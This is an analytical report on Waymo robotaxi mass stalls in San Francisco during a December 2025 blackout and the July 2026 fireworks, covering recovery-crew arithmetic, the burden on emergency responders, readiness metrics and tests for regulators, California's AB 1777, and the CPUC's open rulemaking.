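More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and many of them drove to see the fireworks on the Golden Gate Bridge. Afterwards they tried to leave through the Presidio, the large park at the bridge's southern end. Waymos stopped in long lines, in travel lanes and in a roundabout, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*. Dave Guingona, who spent two hours in the jam, saw people get out of their cars to yell at the driverless Waymos. Some of the robotaxis idled until their batteries ran out.

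Nobody has published an exact count of the cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens, while Waymo mentioned several vehicles in the north of the city. More than 30 were stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks, so "dozens" is probably more accurate.

Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and unplanned road closures. These explain well how its cars got trapped, since everyone else was trapped too, but they don't explain what happened at Lake and Arguello, just outside the Presidio. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a line of Waymos waited there behind a disabled Waymo instead of going round it. Andy Nikolaeff, who lives in the area, said that human drivers slowly realized the Waymos weren't moving and overtook them one by one. Because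 they waited behind a car that needed a crew, several working cars also became obstacles.

Waymo's share of the blame is harder to determine. Barmann (2026) reported in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that Uber wrote a letter pointing to a few key obstructions by Waymos. But Uber is a competitor, and the number of cars would have caused a bad jam anyway. The city also has reason to blame Waymo, because its transport agency had to apologise for transit failures that night.

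Waymo said its roadside team "worked quickly". CBS News reported that, according to city officials, tow trucks took hours to reach the disabled cars because the trucks were stuck in the same congestion. Trock writes that Waymo's staff and the fire department needed several hours to get into the jam. Waymo's statement is compatible with these accounts if the company was counting from when its crews arrived.

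### How a jam delays its own cure

A car that stops in a lane holds up the traffic behind it. The tow truck sent to remove the car has to wait in that traffic, then get out again with the car loaded. The line keeps growing until the truck arrives. Other robotaxis in the line use up their batteries as they wait, so a car that at first needed only a driver may need a flatbed two hours later.

Crews retrieved about one in 13 of the 829 Waymos that entered the blackout area in December. The same share of the invented fleet's 800 cars would be about 60. If the company has 12 crews and each car takes 20 minutes of travel and 20 minutes of work, each crew handles five cars and the last car is cleared after 3 hours and 20 minutes. The table gives the time for the same 60 cars and 12 crews when something slows the crews down.

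| Conditions in the invented example | Minutes per car | Time to clear all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, exact locations | 40 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Ten minutes of searching for each car | 50 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Traffic doubles the travel time | 60 | 5 hours |
| Both | 70 | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| An hour of searching for each car | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes |

The five-hour estimate may be too low, because more cars can break down in the meantime. At the 2% failure rate assumed earlier, the hypothetical blackout adds 12 cars an hour to the crews' list. The crews can clear 18 an hour in ordinary traffic and catch up, but if travel times double, they can clear only 12 and the backlog does not shrink.

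The order of visits matters as much here as it does for remote help. Suppose 12 of the 60 cars are causing all the extra traffic. If the crews go to those 12 first, the remaining trips take the normal time and the whole job takes 3 hours and 40 minutes, compared with the full five hours if they leave them until last.

Crews can also save travel time by clearing cars in groups. During the December blackout, six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo. If the invented fleet's 60 cars stood in ten groups of six, ten crews could each travel to one group and clear it in 2 hours and 20 minutes. Doubling the travel time would add only 20 minutes, and two crews would be free for other work.

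For a planned event, recovery crews can do most of their travel before the jam forms. Matthew Raifman, who leads research on driverless-vehicle policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Star that Waymo's failures were foreseeable, because tens of thousands of people gather for a marathon or a festival on a normal weekend in a big city. A few drivers and a flatbed waiting inside the Presidio before the fireworks would not have had to get through the traffic. They would still have needed somewhere to put the cars, because the parking area was blocked. Sending cars with low batteries home in the afternoon would have been even cheaper.

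### Who should move the cars?

Carroll told San Francisco's supervisors in March 2026 that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", and that her department did not think this was "tenable". Waymo's representatives agreed that the city's responders should stay focused on emergencies. But when Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked what the company would do, Sam Cooper pointed to the 1,000 responders in the city Waymo had helped train online. Mahmood said it sounded as if Waymo still expected responders to do the job and would only train them to do it better.

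A Waymo spokesperson responded that first responders asked for the ability to move its cars, and that the company doesn't want them to do so by default. Responders should keep the ability, because an officer standing next to the car will nearly always be quicker than a crew, as the one in Austin was. But a company shouldn't count on responders instead of paying for enough crews.

TechCrunch found at least six cases in which police or firefighters had to drive a stuck Waymo, according to Libero's *I robotaxi Waymo si bloccano, intervengono le forze dell'ordine*. In one, a fire near Redwood City led the highway patrol to send traffic back the wrong way along a freeway. A Waymo couldn't do this, so the company called 911 to ask for an officer to drive it, and one did about half an hour later. The case is not clear evidence of a company saving money on crews, because a Waymo crew would have had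 to get past the same closure.

Missy Cummings estimates that each blockage takes about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo, and San Francisco's emergency department logs dozens of incidents with driverless cars a month. If 40 of them were blockages, clearing them would take only about 13 hours a month. But that work can fall when emergency crews are already busy. On the day of the blackout, the fire department received 801 calls, against a daily average of 507. Four days after the fireworks, Jonathan Morrison, who heads the federal road-safety regulator, wrote to the industry about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews, The Star reported.

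Bryant Walker Smith argues on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that first responders are in effect subsidising driverless cars. Charging companies for responders' time wouldn't change much. Keeping 12 people on duty day and night at the invented wage of $40 an hour costs about $4.2 million a year, excluding trucks, which is far more than a city could bill for 13 hours a month. A company would hire the crews only if slow clearance cost it much more than those charges, or if the crews had useful work on ordinary days. Closing doors and collecting cars with flat batteries might be enough work for some crews.

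Tow trucks are cheaper because the company pays by the job, but they may not come when everyone needs them. Jalopnik reports that Waymo offered $60 to $80 a tow through Honk, although flatbed work normally costs much more. At $80, a job with an hour of searching and 40 minutes of work pays $48 an hour for a driver and a truck. Tow operators in San Francisco received a flurry of requests during the blackout, and none had to accept. Sending them the car's exact position would cost Waymo almost nothing, and a standby rate agreed in advance would give them a reason to come. Waymo says it has towing partners in each area as well as its own crews, but it has declined to say how many call-outs they handle.

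## Proving that a fleet is ready

San Francisco still doesn't know how long Waymo's cars blocked its streets on 20 December 2025. An official judging whether a fleet could cope with the next blackout must therefore ask the company for evidence. The wording matters, because a company can answer most questions about remote support with a yearly average that looks excellent.

### Seven figures to request

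The table gives a definition for each figure, along with the answer for the invented fleet of 800 cars and 15 assistants.

| Figure | Definition | Invented fleet's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per vehicle-hour | Requests that an assistant had to handle, divided by the hours cars spent on the road, for each type of request | 1 on an ordinary day, 4 in the blackout |
| Handling time | The average and the slowest 5%, from the moment an assistant opens a request until the car can go | 45 seconds on average, 90 in the blackout |
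| Staff on duty by hour | People answering cars in each hour of the year, leaving out breaks and other queues | 15 |
| Share answered in the worst hour | Requests answered within two minutes, in the worst 60 minutes of the year in each city | Under 4% |
| Tested surge multiple | The most work, as a multiple of an ordinary day's, at which the team still answered 95% of requests within two minutes in a test | About 1.4, calculated but untested |
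| Time to pause | Minutes from the first alarm to the order, and from the order until the last car has parked | 8 and 58 |
| Time to clear the road | Time from each stop in a traffic lane until the car has gone, including the longest | 3 hours 20 minutes for the last of 60 cars |

An official can use the first three figures to check the fourth. Multiplying requests by handling time gives the offered load, and a company that reports a load of ten but only nine people on duty has made a mistake.

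The official should also fix the time limit before asking for the surge multiple, because a company that chose its own limit could pick one that gave the multiple it wanted. The invented team's backlog doesn't keep growing as long as its workload stays below 1.5 times the ordinary amount. The team can answer 95% of requests within two minutes at up to about 1.4 times the ordinary workload, but within 30 seconds only at up to about 1.2 times.

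### Why averages hide a mass stall

In a 30-day month the invented fleet sends 576,000 requests, which wait 0.9 seconds on average. If the invented blackout fills one hour of that month, the cars send about 1,200 requests during it, and those wait about 39 minutes each. The average wait rises to about six seconds for the month, and from 0.9 to 1.3 seconds for the year.

A response time of six seconds would still look like very good service in a month when 638 cars stood still at the same time. The stall would not show up in the monthly share of requests answered within two minutes either, only in the share for the blackout hour, under 4%.

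The company should define the worst hour as the worst 60 consecutive minutes, because clock hours can split a stall in two. It should also report each city separately. If it ran ten such fleets, each with its own team, the nine cities with power would raise the combined share for that hour to about 86%, hiding the stall in the tenth.

Even a properly defined worst-hour figure only covers what has happened. A fleet that had no blackout last year will report a good figure, so an official also needs tests.

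### Three tests

**Replaying a past event.** The company runs its current software on recordings from an event such as the December blackout, counts the requests its cars would send now, and feeds them into a model of the queue. The regulator should set the fleet size and staffing used in the model, since Waymo's fleet has grown by about half since February 2026. A replay of the invented blackout would show that even with software that removed nine in ten dark-signal requests, the team would need 26 assistants and have only 15.

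Replay has trouble once the new software behaves differently from the old. If a car waited ten minutes at a junction in December and the new version crosses at once, there is no recording of what it would have met in the next street, so the simulator has to invent what happens there. Replay also tests only the event that was recorded, so a fleet that passes the blackout test could still drive into a flood.

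SFMTA asked the state to make companies test their emergency plans with public agencies, in tabletop exercises and, if a city requests it, on the road. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would manage the emergency talk through their response. In a road test, the city could turn off the traffic signals on a few closed streets and send in 20 robotaxis. Dispatchers would then call the emergency line and order the cars out of the area, and firefighters would try to move one by hand. Several of these steps went wrong on 20 December, and the manual overrides reportedly failed on the Fourth of July.

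A drill of that size can't test the queue, because twenty cars needing help as often as in the invented blackout would keep fewer than two assistants busy. The company also knows the date in advance and can schedule its best people. Planning a realistic drill takes data as well. SFMTA points out that agencies often build tabletop exercises from reviews of past events, and that reviewing the stoppage records together could reveal patterns such as a depot too close to a critical city site. SFCTA is also working with its counterpart in Contra Costa County, across the bay, to use a federal grant for shared emergency protocols.

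In an unannounced load test, an inspector picks the hour and has the company feed recorded scenes into the live queue at perhaps four times the ordinary rate. Requests from real cars go first. In the invented fleet, they would wait roughly ten seconds instead of one, and the inspector could stop the test if the wait passed 30 seconds. The test should run for at least an hour, because on-call staff may need 45 minutes to reach a desk.

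A test that uses recorded cars can make a fleet look more ready than it is. Recorded cars don't drive on to another junction where the traffic lights are out and ask for help again, and they don't trap the cars behind them. Assistants will probably spot the recordings, and may answer faster when a mistake can't hurt anyone. The mobile network is also working normally during the test, which may not be true in a real mass stall. One test proves little about other hours. If the team is too small in one hour out of five, four tests at random times would all miss the problem 41% of the time, and 12 would all miss it 7% of the time.

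An official who can get only one of the three should probably choose the load test. It's cheap, it produces a number, and no outsider has published a measurement of a robotaxi company's remote desk under load.

### The earthquake case

Days after the blackout, Philip Koopman told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't now require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". He called the blackout "a shot across the bow". Two months earlier, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had already written its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), which includes the question of whether an applicant has proven that other road users stay safe when its vehicles lose their connection.

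Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in January that the blackout might be a "dress rehearsal" and that no company could have enough remote operators for such an emergency, according to the CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026). Taxi drivers compete with robotaxis, but a simple calculation supports his claim. If all 800 cars in the invented fleet needed help at once and each answer took three times as long as usual, 15 assistants would need two hours to help them all, even if the communication links kept working.

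Evidence that a fleet is ready for an earthquake should therefore come from cars that get no help. A company could cut the link to one car at a time, on an ordinary night with a person on board, and record whether the car reached the kerb. If 60 trials in a row succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%, by the 3 ÷ n rule used earlier for dark signals. That would leave 40 of the invented fleet's 800 cars in traffic lanes. Lowering the limit to 1%, or eight cars, would take 300 successes in a row.

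Those trials would take place on intact streets, so they wouldn't show how the cars behave among rubble and fallen wires. A company can't strictly prove that its fleet is ready for an event like this. Koopman's phrase sets a lower standard, which a company could meet with trials of this kind and a written plan that includes the point at which the plan would fail. SFMTA wants companies to expand their plans as their fleets grow and to discuss them with the city's emergency agencies. San Francisco burned after the 1906 earthquake, and SFMTA lists gas leaks, fires and blocked evacuation routes among the foreseeable events.

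Mayor Daniel Lurie made a similar demand in July 2026, a few weeks after the Fourth of July jam. He wrote to Toks Omishakin, California's transportation secretary, that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough", KQED reported. He argued that companies should have to prove before deployment that they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns at major events. Lurie otherwise promotes driverless cars as good for the local economy, so his letter is harder to dismiss as hostility. It had no legal force, because a Californian mayor can't set standards for these vehicles.

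### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 1777 passed in 2024, and its duties took effect on 1 July 2026. According to *California AB 1777*, a law firm's summary (Khorrami Martinez, 2026), a company must run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice device. The remote person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it or direct it. When officials order cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to act.

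The summary also says companies have 30 seconds to answer responders' calls, as do news reports of the state's new rules. But a California Assembly committee's analysis, written before the bill passed, applies the limit to the car's voice device, which is for officials standing near the car. CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024), which summarises the enacted version, does the same. The difference matters because the city employee who spent most of a 53-minute call to Waymo on hold in December was using the phone line, and a microphone on the car would not have helped. A city should get a written answer from the state about which calls the limit covers, and should measure how long companies take to answer the phone line.

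An order to keep cars away is legally called an "emergency geofencing message". Under the definitions on FindLaw (2025), dispatchers, police and other first responders can send one, and they need only a street address or a junction to identify the place. An emergency has to be sudden and unexpected, so a city probably can't send one for fireworks it has planned for months.

The amended bill on LegiScan's *Bill Text* gives a company two minutes to "direct its fleet" to leave or avoid the area, but a car waiting for a remote assistant can't carry out the direction. Waymo received its first warning about the Chinatown fire at 5:32 PM. Under the new law, it could have met its deadline at 5:34 and still had a car blocking Grant Avenue when a dispatcher phoned nine minutes later. None of the duties in AB 1777 limits how long a car may wait for a remote assistant.

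The Department of Motor Vehicles has more room to act. Its 2026 rules define remote driving and let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. According to a later California Assembly analysis, state law requires the department to approve a company that has met the regulations and completed the testing needed to satisfy the department that its vehicles are safe. That testing could include a surge test. After the blackout, the department promised that remote drivers would meet high standards of responsiveness, but Waymo's remote staff are assistants rather than drivers, so a response-time standard would have to cover assistants explicitly. SFMTA has published comments to the department that criticise the "absence of performance time-standards and data collection". They also describe how an officer at a stopped car has to do things such as get a remote assistant's attention and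 ask for a door to open, without being sure that the car will stay put.

### The commission's open rulemaking

The CPUC opened its current rulemaking on driverless passenger service, R.25-08-013, in August 2025. In January 2026, its judge asked the companies about the blackout. Waymo answered that it saw no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking to address, because its cars had recognised most dead signals and it had already found improvements. But the company has published no results for those improvements, and they don't address crowds or floods, which caused its next two large stalls in the city.

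San Francisco asked the CPUC to make disaster planning an early priority. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed on 4 September, contains nothing on emergency plans, stoppage events or remote staffing. It covers exemptions from older rules, suspended permits, the publication of operating areas, airports and vehicles without steering wheels. The commissioners could vote on it from 8 October. It had no legal effect before a vote, and the rulemaking stays open afterwards.

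Part of the explanation may be the CPUC's focus on passengers. At the January hearing Baker said his first priority was the safety of fare payers, and the main safety document a driverless company files with the CPUC is a Passenger Safety Plan. A patient in a delayed ambulance isn't a fare payer, and the DMV looks mainly at the vehicle, so a failure of the remote desk that hurts people outside the car doesn't fit well into either agency's usual work.

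One part of the proposal that could still be useful would require a company with a suspended permit to show CPUC staff that it has resolved the cause before carrying passengers again. After a suspension for a mass stall, staff could ask for the result of a load test. San Francisco and several other local agencies wanted the commissioners to make these decisions themselves in most cases.

### What a stoppage event measures

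The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) already collects some of the evidence a city needs. Under a 2024 decision, companies must report individual stoppage events to it. Before the CPUC adopted its definition of a stoppage event, Waymo objected that only an expert reviewing each stop could be certain the car had needed help. Waymo repeated that argument after the blackout.

The objection is correct about any single stop, but a sample would answer most of it. An independent expert could review 200 of the 1,593 stops from 20 December, chosen at random, and estimate the share that truly needed help to within about seven percentage points. At ten minutes a stop, this would take one person less than a working week. The distinction hardly matters to a bus waiting behind the car, which stood in the road for at least two minutes whether or not it needed help.

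The measure has worse problems. If 600 cars each waited 110 seconds, the company would file no individual reports, and the stops would appear only in its monthly total. A low count can also mislead, because a company can reduce it by letting cars cross junctions with less certainty. And a total, like the 1,593, doesn't show how many cars were stopped at once.

That last fault is easy to fix. A spreadsheet listing the start time, length and place of every stop in the individual reports would be enough to work out how many cars were stopped in any minute of the evening, and on which streets. SFMTA writes that San Francisco can't do this because Waymo claims confidentiality for the detailed reports.

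### The dispute over secrecy

At the hearing on 9 January, the judge, Robert Mason, asked Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, whether the number of cars that had stopped was confidential. Stoddard said it was a trade secret. Mason asked whether a total alone, such as 75 cars, would be confidential. Stoddard said it would, arguing that anyone could combine it with a map of the dark traffic lights and learn how intensively Waymo uses its fleet. Mason pointed out that the CPUC had not yet ruled on such claims.

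In a January ruling, CPUC (2026), the judge then required any company that wanted to keep an answer confidential to justify the claim in a detailed declaration, file a redacted public version and give the commissioner the full one under seal. On 30 January Waymo published the 1,593 stops. It called the release voluntary and wrote in a footnote that it was not giving up its confidentiality claims over its quarterly reports.

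The release weakens the original argument. The same filing also showed that 829 Waymo cars had entered the blackout area, a figure that shows more about fleet use than a count of stops does. Yet in March the company again refused to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars or how long the blockages lasted.

Operators have some reason not to publish request rates and hourly staffing. The figures would reveal to competitors how good the software is and what each ride costs to support, and would reveal to anyone who wanted to overwhelm the remote desk when it has the fewest people. Raw totals can also mislead. The county's transportation authority, for example, described 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Publicly ranking companies by their number of requests could push them to make cars ask for help less often than they should.

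These reasons apply much better to staffing figures than to stops on public streets, which anyone on the pavement can see. Gruberg argued that the public's need to know in an emergency overrides any claim to confidentiality. SFMTA fears another fight like the one over data from ride-hailing companies such as Uber, which it says have litigated the same points for more than a decade. It wants the CPUC to list the data that will be public unless a company shows it should be confidential.

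A workable list would make the time, place and length of every stop public after about a month, and give staffing and request rates confidentially to regulators and the city's emergency managers. Baker's proposed September decision takes a similar approach to a smaller matter, the limits on where and when Tesla's cars operate. Tesla argued that these limits contain trade secrets. The proposal would make the general limits public and keep the technical detail private.

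### Federal proposals and China's permit halt

No federal statute in the United States covers the safety of driverless vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bipartisan House bill, would be the first, but it was still a draft in May, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Versions from 2017 and 2021 did not pass. Missy Cummings wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and impose the backup requirement she proposes. Senator Markey's planned bill would cover remote assistants, but his office's March outline includes no test of how many cars they can help at once.

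China moved faster, suspending new permits nationwide a few weeks after more than 100 Baidu cars stopped in Wuhan, Gioino writes, citing Bloomberg. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, begin new tests or enter more cities. The suspension kept the problem from growing, but it applied to every operator, including those with no part in the failure. Neither Baidu nor the authorities have published the cause, so other companies can't tell what evidence would show that their own cars are safe from it.

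Companies cooperate best with San Francisco's agencies while a permit decision is pending, according to SFMTA. A regulator can use that pressure by requiring proof of readiness before a fleet grows. The state could require a new load test and an updated emergency plan for each 25% increase in fleet size, and hold back the extra cars until the company passes. A company with better software would need fewer remote assistants to pass, and one that failed could keep running its existing cars while it fixed the problem.
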